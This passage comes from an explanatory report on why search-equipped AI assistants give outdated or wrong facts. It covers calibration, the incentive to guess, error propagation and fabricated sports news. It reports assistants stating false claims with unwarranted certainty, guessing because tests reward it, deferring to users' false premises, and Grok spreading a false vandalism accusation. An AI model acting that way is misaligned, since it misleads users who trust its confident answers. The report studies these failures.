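Stale information is therefore the more likely cause of a wrong answer about a well-known player whose club appears on an up-to-date page. Weak tracking probably matters more in the hours after a trade between several teams, before anyone has updated the rosters, and for changes that take effect without a new report, such as the end of a loan.

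An experiment could separate the two causes by turning search off and giving a model the same information as either a current squad list or the dated events that led to it. Half the players would be real and half invented, since a model cannot have memorized an invented player's club.

| Players | What the model reads | Likely cause of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | Current squad list | Misreading the text |
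| Invented | Dated events | Misreading or weak tracking |
| Real | Current squad list | Misreading or interference from stored knowledge |
| Real | Dated events | Any of these |

If weak tracking is a separate cause, models should do worse with the events than with the list even for invented players, and the gap should widen as events are added. Extra errors about real players would show how strongly stored knowledge interferes. If models did well in all four conditions but still gave old rosters when they searched the web, the problem would be finding current evidence. The histories should include players who return, share a name or never move, because an average over ordinary transfers could hide the failures seen in the box and swap experiments.

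## Why wrong answers sound certain

Whether an assistant gives Gordon's old club because of an outdated page or a missed transfer, the user usually reads the same flat sentence: "Anthony Gordon plays for Newcastle United." Nothing in it shows how likely it is to be wrong. Certainty can refer to four different things here:

- Tone is how sure the wording sounds, which depends on phrases such as "probably" or "as of January".
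- Stated confidence is the figure a model gives when someone asks how sure it is, such as 0.9.
- Internal probability is the chance the model assigns to the words of its answer, calculated from the scores that determine each next word.
- User trust is how likely the reader thinks the answer is to be right.

A confident tone can hide doubts that were in the source. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. In July and August 2025, 12 of the tools' 40 responses contained unsupported statements. The tools repeated opinions as facts more often than they invented names or numbers, which they rarely did. For example, one response turned a senator's view at a hearing into a plain statement about TikTok's dangers. The sample is small, and only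 one person labelled the responses. An assistant that treats transfer rumours this way would turn "Southmere close in on Tarrant" into "Tarrant is joining Southmere".

A model's stated confidence can also differ from its internal probability. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, a 2025 study, tested older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B on 2,487 exam questions. All the models gave confidence scores above 80 out of 100 for both right and wrong answers. Their internal probabilities were also high, but exceeded 80% significantly more often for right answers than for wrong ones.

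A model's internal probability can be high for a false claim, however. In the earlier example of a player who moved six weeks before the training cutoff, the model gave the old club a probability of 0.96 because most of the text about him predated the move. If it then said flatly that he plays for the old club, its wording would match its internal probability, and the error would be in the probability.

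### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model assigns a confidence of 0.8 to each of 100 answers, about 80 of them are correct.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

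ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 at 0.6, of which 22 are right. Accuracy is 0.75 in the first group and 0.55 in the second, so the gaps are 0.15 and 0.05:

ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11

A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't guarantee that the confidence figures are useful. The model in this example got 67 of 100 answers right. If it had stated 0.67 for every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but the figures wouldn't have helped anyone tell which 33 were wrong. ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

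A model's calibration on time-sensitive facts can get worse even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a model knew every player's club at its cutoff in February 2026 and gave each answer a confidence of 1. Its expected calibration error (ECE) would have risen from zero at the cutoff to 0.23 by early December, when only about 77% of those clubs were still correct.

### What searching does to confidence

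Search can replace old information with new, but it can also make a model's stated confidence less reliable. In August 2026, Kale tested the stated confidence of four models on 783 questions about fixed facts, with search off and then on. Accuracy rose for every model with search on, but so did expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, search off | Accuracy, search on | ECE, search off | ECE, search on |
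|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Kale concludes that search made the models overconfident, but overconfidence alone can't explain these figures. Confidence can't exceed 1, so a model that is overconfident in every group can't have an ECE above 1 minus its accuracy. For GPT-5 with search, that limit is 0.093, but the reported ECE is 0.17. The other three models also exceed their limits, Claude Haiku 4.5 only slightly. Either the models were underconfident about some answers, or the accuracy and ECE figures come from different sets of answers.

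The study's Brier scores raise the same doubt. A Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave 0.5 as its confidence would score 0.25. With search on, the four models scored between 0.29 and 0.41, although most of their answers were right. Their stated confidence seems to have become less reliable, but it isn't clear whether it always became too high. Kale also didn't report calibration for the facts that had changed, where stale answers are most likely.

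#### Why a search might raise confidence whatever it finds

Wrong answers may sound certain because a model's confidence reflects how well searching usually works. If searches lead to the right answer nine times in ten, 90% confidence is reasonable on average. But it is too high when the question is which club a player who has just moved plays for, because many pages still name the old club.

A model may also treat an old page as independent support for its stored answer, when both reflect the same old news reports. Suppose there is a 0.77 chance that a player is still at the club the model has stored. If he is, a search result names that club 95% of the time. If he has left, a result still names it with probability s. Once the model sees the stored club in the results, the chance that he is still there is

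P = (0.77 × 0.95) / (0.77 × 0.95 + 0.23 × s)

If old pages were rare and s were 0.05, P would be about 0.98, and a confident answer would be justified. But Walters and colleagues tested 47 sports transfers, and 33 had at least one snippet that gave the old club. That suggests s is near 0.70, which lowers P to about 0.82. If s were 0.95, the search result would add no information, and P would stay at 0.77.

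No study in this area has tested these explanations directly, but two earlier results fit them. Xie and colleagues found that search made models less likely to decline questions that had no answer. Walters and colleagues found that qwen3-8b accepted far more false claims about players' clubs once it had search results. In both cases, search results seem to have made models more likely to commit to an answer.

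Search doesn't always make a system overconfident. *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection* (2024) describes a fact-checking system, built on much older models, that became less certain and better calibrated when it could search. On hard research questions in Chinese, *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025) found calibration errors ranging from 9% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 61% for ByteDance's Doubao. Both products searched the web, so calibration depends heavily on the system.

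More recently, *LoHoSearch* (2026) found consistently high calibration errors among search agents on questions requiring long searches. The best model, GPT-5.5, answered 34.7% of them correctly. Some models left out the confidence figure, which makes the measurements less precise. Low accuracy also leaves more room for overconfidence, so these errors aren't comparable with those on a question about one player's club.

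### Do tests teach models to guess?

An assistant that isn't sure could say so. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess instead because the usual tests reward it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. After training on text, a model is bound to be unsure of some facts. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, for example, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training.
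2. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".
3. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while abstention, or declining to answer, earns none. Guessing wins whenever p is above zero.
4. Developers use these scores to choose training methods and decide which models to release.
5. Development therefore favours models that guess.

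The first premise comes from a mathematical proof about a simplified setting in which facts follow no pattern. For the second, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The third is simple arithmetic, and it applies equally to a model with search, because guessing still scores better than admitting failure when the search finds nothing useful. The fourth is harder to check from outside, because companies don't publish everything they reward in training.

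Their proposed remedy is to state a penalty for errors in the test's instructions. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a guess earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs three points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. With t = 0.9, an error costs nine points.

#### A trial of the remedy

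The same team tested this idea in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They gave four models 4,326 factual questions, first without mentioning how they would score the answers. They also tried a simple check in which the model answered twice, compared the answers and abstained if they disagreed. The shares in the table are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

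| Model | Right / wrong / no answer | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The check cut wrong answers by a third to two-thirds, but every model also lost some right answers. A company that looked only at accuracy would reject the check, which is the problem raised in the argument.

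Kalai and colleagues then put the scoring rule in the question. With a penalty of one point per error, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, even without the check. So the models could withhold some of their weaker guesses when told that errors would lose points. But they still guessed too often. With penalties of three and nine points, all four models averaged below zero without the check, so they would have scored better by never answering.

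#### Objections

The argument that models guess when they are unsure explains invented answers better than stale ones. A model that gives a player's old club a probability of 0.96 is already confident, so even a nine-point penalty for a wrong answer would not make it abstain. Checking whether it gives the same answer twice would not help much either, because it would probably name the old club both times. To abstain in the right cases, the model would have to account for the chance that the fact has changed since its cutoff.

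Scoring also can't explain why models differ so much. Claude Opus 4.5 left a third of the questions unanswered and Gemini 3 Pro about 1%, although their developers face the same public tests. The website Live in the Future, a secondary source, lists 2026 results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The test's "hallucination rate" is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, out of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

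Despite the incentive to guess, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini often abstained on the same set of factual questions. It made far fewer errors than the older o4-mini, although its accuracy was slightly lower. Three of the paper's four authors were at OpenAI when they wrote the 2025 version, and they blame public tests for much of the problem. But a company can penalise wrong answers in its own training regardless of how public tests are scored.

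Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty, which is that users seldom say how sure they want an assistant to be. Their scoring also has no category for a hedged answer. "Newcastle United as of January 2026, but he may have moved since" is much more useful than a flat "Newcastle United" or "I don't know", but the scoring has to put it in one of its three categories.

### How often assistants hedge

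The best-known test of hedging in search products dates from February 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest. The Tow Center gave eight search assistants excerpts from 200 news articles and asked each for the headline, publisher, date and web address. It chose excerpts that brought up the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. According to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published that March, the assistants answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly.

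ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles. It signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses and never declined to answer. Even if all 15 of those responses were wrong, the other 119 errors (89%) carried no warning. Microsoft's Copilot, by contrast, declined more questions than it answered. The Decoder's *ChatGPT search provides inaccurate sources even for OpenAI partner publishers* reports an earlier Tow Center test in which ChatGPT was at least partly wrong on 153 of 200 quotations and admitted failure on seven.

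In these tests, assistants had to find the source of a quotation, which is harder than naming a player's club. The Tow Center also ran each query only once, and the products have changed a great deal since then.

#### Forecasting football games

Models aren't overconfident about everything. In the Carnegie Mellon University study *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-3.5, Google's Bard and 502 people to predict American football games between November 2023 and January 2024, and to estimate how many of their predictions would be right.

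| Forecaster | Predictions that were right | Own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% |
| Google Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% |
| People | 60.6% | 58.7% |

On average, ChatGPT's estimate was almost exactly right, Bard was somewhat overconfident and people were slightly underconfident. In individual weeks, ChatGPT's estimate was off by an average of 9 percentage points, compared with 16 for a typical person. The comparison covers only nine weeks of ChatGPT's forecasts and ten of Bard's.

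The models did much worse at judging their own performance on a drawing game. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's account of the study for the university, reports that Gemini predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches but recognised fewer than one on average. Afterwards, it estimated that it had identified more than 14.

The football forecasts may have been easier to calibrate because the researchers supplied each team's results so far, and because everyone knows that a game's outcome is uncertain. A question about a player's current club has a definite answer, and a model may have no sign that its answer is out of date. Daniel Oppenheimer, one of the researchers, told Bittel that an assistant asked for London's population would have searched the web and been perfectly calibrated, but Kale's later results make that doubtful as a general rule.

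#### Correcting a user who is right

An assistant can also confidently contradict someone who is right, as ChatGPT and Perplexity did when they denied Maduro's capture. In *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It* (2026), the blogger shubhamg measured how often this happened with one question about the American sitcom *Seinfeld*. The user correctly remembered that a plot was about the character Jerry. With search off, Claude Opus 4.8 told the user in 19 of 30 tries that it was about another character, George. Claude Opus 5, tested within a day of its release, did so in 2 of 30, and Claude Fable 5 never did.

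The wording mattered a great deal. These tries used the blogger's original message, which was full of typing errors. When asked clearly which character it was, Opus 4.8 was wrong only once in 180 tries. A test with only clearly worded questions would have missed the problem almost entirely.

The blogger's explanation is that models favour the version of a story that comes most easily from their training text. The plot involves a lie detector and George is the show's habitual liar, so a version about him comes easily. A player's old club could have a similar advantage because much more text supports it. But in the blogger's wider tests, models never replaced a true fact about a real person with a false one, though they sometimes disputed the fact or asked for a source. Those facts were all well documented, so the tests don't show how models respond when a user knows about a transfer that happened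 after the training cutoff.

When shubhamg offered a search tool, Opus 4.8 tried to use it in at most 17% of calls. Opus 5 tried to use it in 8% of calls at a low reasoning setting and in every call at a high one. The tool returned no results, so this measured only whether the models tried to search. The study's main comparison uses only one question. Opus 5 was asked it just 30 times, so its true error rate on that question could be anywhere from about 1% to 22%.

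### How far users trust the answers

Users can't see a model's internal probability for an answer and tend to overestimate it. Cash and colleagues cite an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which people's confidence in models' answers was higher than the models' internal probabilities. In another, by Colombatto and Fleming, people thought an AI system was more confident than a person who had given the same answer.

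Oppenheimer suggests that people are used to reading doubt in a frown or a slow reply, and a chatbot gives few such signs. Citations may increase trust further. A BBC report quoted by CJR found that audiences are more likely to trust an answer that cites a well-known brand such as the BBC, even if the answer is wrong. An unfaithful citation, which links to a page that contradicts the answer, is therefore especially misleading to anyone who doesn't open it.

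Asking the assistant how sure it is helps only partly. Trent Cash, lead author of the Carnegie Mellon study, told Bittel that low stated confidence is a good reason to distrust an answer. High confidence is much less informative. The medical models, for example, gave confidence ratings above 80 out of 100 for both right and wrong answers.

Relying on an assistant can also change how people judge their own knowledge. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which people who used tools such as ChatGPT scored higher on logical reasoning tests than those who worked alone, but consistently overestimated how well they had done. Tom's Guide's *I put ChatGPT to the test* describes an experiment by Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft Research in which people who used an AI assistant for difficult questions became far less likely to admit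 they didn't know the answer. They also became more confident in their responses, even when the assistant had led them to a wrong answer.

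## How one wrong fact leads to others

An assistant that still lists Anthony Gordon as a Newcastle United player after he has left is likely to get his coach, teammates and next match wrong too. This is called error propagation. A mistake at one step becomes the input to a later step, which then gives a wrong result even if that step works correctly. Errors can spread this way within a search, an answer or a long conversation. They can also spread across the web, when sites copy a false article and an assistant cites one of the copies.

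### Multiplying the stages

Suppose an assistant interprets a question correctly with probability 0.92, finds a page with the current value with probability 0.95, reads it correctly with probability 0.90 and writes an answer that matches it with probability 0.95. As with the four search steps earlier, the chance of a correct answer is the product:

0.92 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.75

One answer in four is wrong.

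Multiplying the success rates assumes that each one measures the chance of success once the earlier stages have succeeded. But a company is more likely to test each stage separately, on all its questions. The overall success rate then depends on how much the failures overlap. It could be anywhere from 72%, if no question failed at more than one stage, to 90%, if the failures overlapped as much as possible.

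Errors in writing the query, choosing a page and reading it are likely to overlap on some questions, because one outdated belief can cause all three. For a given number of errors, this overlap means fewer wrong answers overall, but the better average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 12% of the questions are about facts that have changed, and all the wrong answers are to those questions. An assistant that is right 90% of the time overall would then be right on only one in six questions about changed facts.

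A later stage can also correct an earlier mistake. If a final check corrected half of the wrong answers, the share of correct answers would rise from 0.75 to 0.87, or to 0.84 if the check also made one in twenty right answers wrong. A check that relied on the same outdated page would correct far fewer.

*Explore Before Committing* (2026) labels each failed search by its earliest decisive error, much as Kale's annotators did. On GAIA, a test of multi-step questions, only about 6% of failures came from a wrong early direction, and more came when the model put its answer together. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find, wrong early directions were the main problem.

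### Within one search

When GPT-5.6 Luna put the name of PayPal's former chief executive into its query, it found an old page that confirmed the name. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) measured how often a wrong starting belief has this effect. Xiao and Yu invented small worlds, each made up of 19 to 29 very short documents, so that models could not rely on stored knowledge. The user asked a question such as who wrote a certain book of tables. In half of the trials compared here, the user also suggested a wrong name, said they were unsure and asked the model to check.

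The table shows how much the wrong suggestion lowered three rates, in percentage points. Opposing evidence means a document that supports the right answer.

| Model (November 2026) | Correct answers | Trials that found opposing evidence | Trials that opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
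| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The user's wrong suggestion affected the models at different stages. The two GPT models mostly stopped finding the opposing evidence, while Qwen3-Next usually found it but opened it less often. The other three models in the table usually opened it and still did worse. In 45% of the trials in which MiniMax opened opposing evidence, it gave a wrong answer containing the user's suggestion. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy, so a model can recover from a wrong suggestion.

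These results may not carry over fully to stale beliefs. The search tool matched only keywords, so a query containing the wrong name favoured documents with that name. The models may also have been deferring to the user. When they stated their own guess before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent. But those guesses were not based on evidence, whereas a model's belief that a player is still at an old club is supported by years of match reports.

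Xiao and Yu also found that early results and early work affect what a model does next:

- Moving a document that supported the wrong answer to the top of the first page of results, ahead of one that supported the right answer, made nine of the ten models detectably more likely to give the wrong answer, by 8 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the evidence in full and did not have to search, the order had a detectable effect on only one of them.
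- After ten searches that led nowhere, Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in 23.5% of trials. After ten neutral searches of similar length, it did so in 87%. The effect was much smaller in seven other models and absent in MiniMax.

A model can also stop searching too early. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) describes how one supporting document can lead a model to write similar queries, open more pages that agree, and stop before it finds any that disagree. The pages it opens are then a biased sample of those it could have found.

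Telling the model to look for evidence against its leading answer may help. In Xiao and Yu's trials with a wrong suggestion, this instruction raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points and Qwen3-Next's by 23, but lowered MiniMax's by 10.5, even though MiniMax opened opposing evidence more often. *FALCA* (2026) builds the same idea into training. A component called the Falsifier challenges each candidate answer before it enters the notes that later steps use.

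### When the question contains the error

The user can also introduce the first wrong fact by assuming it in a question rather than offering it as a guess, as in the earlier question about Gordon's goals for Newcastle this season. Suzgun and colleagues examined how chatbots with search handle such questions in their February 2026 news test.

The researchers took questions based on four days of BBC coverage of the United States and Canada and used Gemini 3 Flash to change one detail in each. For example, one question asked what share of a policy plan the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC had reported 53%, but the figure came from the Center for Progressive Reform. Another asked about the six survivors of an avalanche but used details that described the nine people who died. Each question had six options, including "Insufficient information to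 answer".

Four models answered 100 altered questions each. On the original questions they had scored between 88% and 96%.

| Model (February 2026) | Correct on altered questions | Flagged the false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

GPT-5 did barely better than random guessing, which would score about 17%. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that the models often treated the user's version of events as true and then looked for material that fitted it.

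Noticing a false premise and answering correctly were partly separate skills. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80 false premises but gave only 55 correct answers, so it chose a wrong option on at least 25 of the questions it had flagged. Grok 4 answered at least 11 questions correctly without flagging the false premise. The researchers say this is because its search often recovered the real facts, which would mean that a later stage corrected an earlier miss.

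The scoring may explain part of this gap. The paper describes a correct answer in one place as rejecting the premise or recovering the facts, and in another as abstaining. On the Heritage Foundation question, a model could point out that the figure came from another group but still choose 53%. It would lose the point, even though its reply would have been useful to a reader. The test was also small, English-only, and designed to mislead. Suzgun and colleagues call its results "suggestive probes", not a measure of everyday performance.

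### Within one answer

Emil Tarrant, the invented footballer, has played for Southmere since August 2026. Suppose a user asks in December for a preview of Northport against Southmere, and the assistant still treats Tarrant as a Northport player. It puts him in Northport's line-up, leaves him out of Southmere's, discusses how Southmere's defenders will cope with him, and predicts a Northport win. Each statement follows sensibly from the one before, so the preview reads well.

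The assistant's forecast margin is wrong by twice Tarrant's contribution, because it counts him for Northport instead of Southmere. Suppose Northport would average 1.3 goals without him and Southmere 1.1, and he adds 0.4 to whichever side he plays for. The correct forecast is 1.5 to 1.3 in Southmere's favour, but the assistant forecasts 1.7 to 1.1 in Northport's, an error of 0.8 goals in the margin.

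*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can also invent new falsehoods to support its first one. The researchers put 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections to GPT-4 and to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and explained afterwards. ChatGPT was right 40% of the time and GPT-4 was right 17% of the time.

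When GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 is not prime, it supported this by stating that 13 × 745 = 9,677. Asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor. Across the three sets of questions, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false supporting claims as false in a new conversation, and GPT-4 identified 87%. Zhang and colleagues argue that training teaches models to continue a text consistently, so a model that has answered "no" goes on to produce reasons for "no". However, the follow-up questions covered only false claims, so a model that tended to answer "no" would also have done well on them.

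Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed all the errors about senators and left error rates of at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. Today's reasoning models work this way by default, so the original error rates no longer apply. But one wrong fact may still lead to others, because about 95% of the wrong answers GPT-4 still gave contained a false claim that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately.

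*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) looked for the same pattern in long factual answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It compared how often an unsupported claim followed another unsupported claim with how often one followed a supported claim. The ratio rose with model size, from 1.28 to 2.85. Part of this reflects difficult topics, on which a model gets many things wrong. In answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the ratio was lower, rising from 1.08 to 1.71. A higher ratio doesn't mean more errors overall, because the ratio also rises when a model makes fewer errors after supported claims.

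### Across a conversation

If an assistant has wrongly told a user that Tarrant plays for Northport, and the user then asks "When is his next match?", the assistant may look up Northport's fixtures. The date it finds will be accurate and the page it cites will be current, but Tarrant won't be playing, and the answer won't mention the wrong fact it was based on.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that models rely on their own earlier replies. In its experiments, a simulated user revealed the instructions for each of 600 tasks, such as writing code or solving arithmetic problems, one piece per message. In one task, the user first asked how long it would be before Jay was ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentioned how fast Jay made snowballs and how fast they melted.

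In a study of 15 models from 2024 and 2025, the average score was 39% lower when an instruction was spread over several messages than when the models received it all at once. The models lost little of their ability, since their best attempts were only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. They tended to guess at missing details, give a full answer too early and then build on it even when it was wrong. Splitting the instruction across two messages was enough to cause the problem in the two models tested for this. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

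In a smaller comparison on four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the details arrived gradually, 76.6% when a final message repeated them all, and 90.9% when it received the same list at the start of a new conversation. The model had the same information in the last two cases, so most of the 14-point difference probably comes from what was already in the conversation, including its own wrong answers.

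Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the diagnosis in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They blame a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them, and report a method that significantly reduces the loss. If they are right, stating the missing facts clearly should fix most of the problem. GPT-4o's improvement after the last message fits this view, but the remaining 14 points are harder to explain.

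Neither paper tested search or outdated facts, and the models Laban and colleagues tested are now old. Still, if a user notices that an assistant has named the wrong club, the comparison is a reason to start a new conversation and state the right club there.

### Across the web

Before NBA teams could sign free agents on 30 June 2026, the website Last Word On Sports published an article under a headline that began "Blockbuster 4-Team Rockets Trade Sends Kevin Durant To Timberwolves". There had been no trade. Front Office Sports' *Yahoo Sports Syndicates False Kevin Durant Trade Story* (2026) traces what happened next:

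1. Yahoo Sports republished the article automatically. It doesn't edit the pieces it takes from other sites, and didn't know about the false headline until Front Office Sports raised it.
2. Over seven days, people searched Google more than 100,000 times for "Kevin Durant trade Minnesota Timberwolves". Front Office Sports calls the article the "likely culprit".
3. Other news outlets published articles explaining that the trade had not happened.
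4. Last Word On Sports blamed human error, changed the headline to describe the trade as rumoured and issued a correction. Yahoo kept the corrected article online.

Durant was still a Houston player on 3 September, when International Business Times' *Kevin Durant To Celtics?* (2026) reported speculation about a different move.

No AI assistant has been shown to repeat the Durant story. Neither Front Office Sports nor Complex's *No, Kevin Durant Did Not Get Traded to the Minnesota Timberwolves* mentions an assistant. The case shows only how a false roster fact can reach a large site and attract searches.

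An assistant that read only search snippets might have seen the headline without the text, which opened by describing the off-season as a time of speculation. Even the Complex article has a photo caption with the question of whether Durant is "Really Getting Traded from the Minnesota Timberwolves", as if he already played there. Misleading trade headlines are also older than chatbots. In January 2017, according to Snopes, a website ran a headline saying that Rajon Rondo had been traded for Anthony Davis, although the article didn't say so.

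Copies make a false report look better supported than it is. Suppose a rumoured trade has a 2% chance of being real, every site reports real trades, and each site has a 5% chance of reporting a false one as done. If three sites report the trade independently, the chance that it is real is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05³) ≈ 0.99

If two of the three merely copied the other, there is only one piece of evidence, and the chance is

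0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.29

An assistant that counts pages without asking where they got the story would be almost certain of a trade that probably never happened.

#### Fabricated sports news

The Durant headline was apparently a mistake, but some people invent sports news for money. Front Office Sports' *How Sports Became Ground Zero for AI Slop* (2026) reports that the most common fabrications are quotations, schedule changes and players' deaths. Facebook pages posing as fan sites publish these stories, some of them more than 50 times a day, and link to sites full of advertisements. People then share screenshots on other platforms. The American football player George Kittle had to deny a made-up quotation attributed to him about the murdered activist Charlie Kirk.

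Much of this comes from an investigation by Alethea, which has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells protection against online disinformation. According to Storyboard18, Alethea also found announcements that linked the same player or coach to several teams at once. Such announcements could directly cause wrong answers about a team's roster, but none of these reports measures how often fabricated posts reach search assistants.

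Chatbots have accepted false sports stories in a few documented cases. In 2025, Grok confirmed a parody account's claim that the basketball player Devin Booker had given $20,000 to a fundraiser for the restaurant chain Hooters, Sportskeeda reported. The OECD's *Grok AI Spreads False Vandalism Accusation Against NBA Star Klay Thompson* (2024) describes a case from a year earlier, in which Grok misread basketball slang and produced a story accusing another player of vandalism.

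Outside sport, there is better evidence that assistants cite false articles. In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, began asking ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about claims it was about to check. It recorded 39 major errors in five months, many of them about fake or mislabelled images. One Gemini reply included the false claim that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks.

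Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors don't give an error rate. Google objected that the models were out of date, and OpenAI objected that developer access differs from the normal ChatGPT product.

Full Fact also repeated its questions after publishing its articles. Some models then gave corrected answers, often citing the new fact check, so a true article can spread the same way as a false one. Other models kept their original answers. Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but wrongly stated in the same correction that he was not the mayor.

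## Live search and data feeds, with rosters and prices as tests

A live search changes the text a model reads before it answers. For example, it can add this morning's report about Gordon to a question about his club. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can still lose track of a series of transfers, rely on an old page or sound too sure. Fresh text can help a great deal, as Kale's outside pipeline showed, and some models stopped repeating old clubs once the player's page was in the prompt. The gain depends on which text the model receives and in what form.

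### FreshPrompt

Vu and colleagues, who introduced the FreshQA questions, also built FreshPrompt, an early method for answering them with a search engine. It gave the model no choice about searching. For each question, the software took these steps:

1. It sent the question, word for word, to Google Search.
2. It collected the ordinary results and the material around them, such as Google's answer box and related questions that other people ask.
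3. It put every item into the same format, with its source, date, title, snippet and highlighted words.
4. It sorted the items from oldest to newest and kept the last ten (five for GPT-3.5), so that the newest came closest to the question.
5. It placed five worked examples at the start of the prompt, each with the reasoning that led from the items to the most up-to-date answer.
6. It asked the model to reason over the items and answer.

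The researchers tested GPT-4 on 26 April 2023. They counted a response as correct only if every claim in it was accurate and up to date.

| FreshQA questions | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with FreshPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | 64.3% | 94.4% |
| Slow-changing | 4.0% | 77.6% |
| Fast-changing | 12.0% | 59.2% |
| False-premise | 33.9% | 71.0% |
| All | 28.6% | 75.6% |

Part of the gain came from answering questions GPT-4 had refused, rather than from correcting stale answers. Without search, it refused to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions and got at most 28% of them wrong, so at least 19 points of the 47-point gain on these questions must have come from refused ones.

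The number of items mattered more than their order. GPT-4 scored 61.4% with one item and 77.6% with fifteen. In a version that used only snippets, sorting by date gave 74.8%, Google's order 74.0% and a random order 72.4%. Telling GPT-3.5 to check the question's premise raised its score on false-premise questions from 36.3% to 59.7%, but lowered its overall score from 56.0% to 35.2%.

### Current tests of search

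FreshQA is no longer a good test of search, because newer models can answer most of its questions without searching. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) gave the latest version of FreshQA to models with no internet access. GPT-5.2 scored 72.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 74.3%, close to GPT-4's result with search in 2023. On the fast-changing questions, both scored about 47%. The comparison with GPT-4 is rough, because the answers and the marking had changed since 2023.

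LiveNewsBench avoids this problem with new questions every quarter. Its software takes major events from Wikipedia's archive of current events, gathers news articles about each one, and has GPT-5.1 write questions that require more than one article to answer. The first set covered November and December 2025, and one of the researchers checked questions by hand until 200 had passed. In the main test, models could run up to five searches and open up to five pages. The researchers also tested two developers' own search systems.

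| Model | No search | Up to five searches | Developer's own search |
|---|---|---|---|
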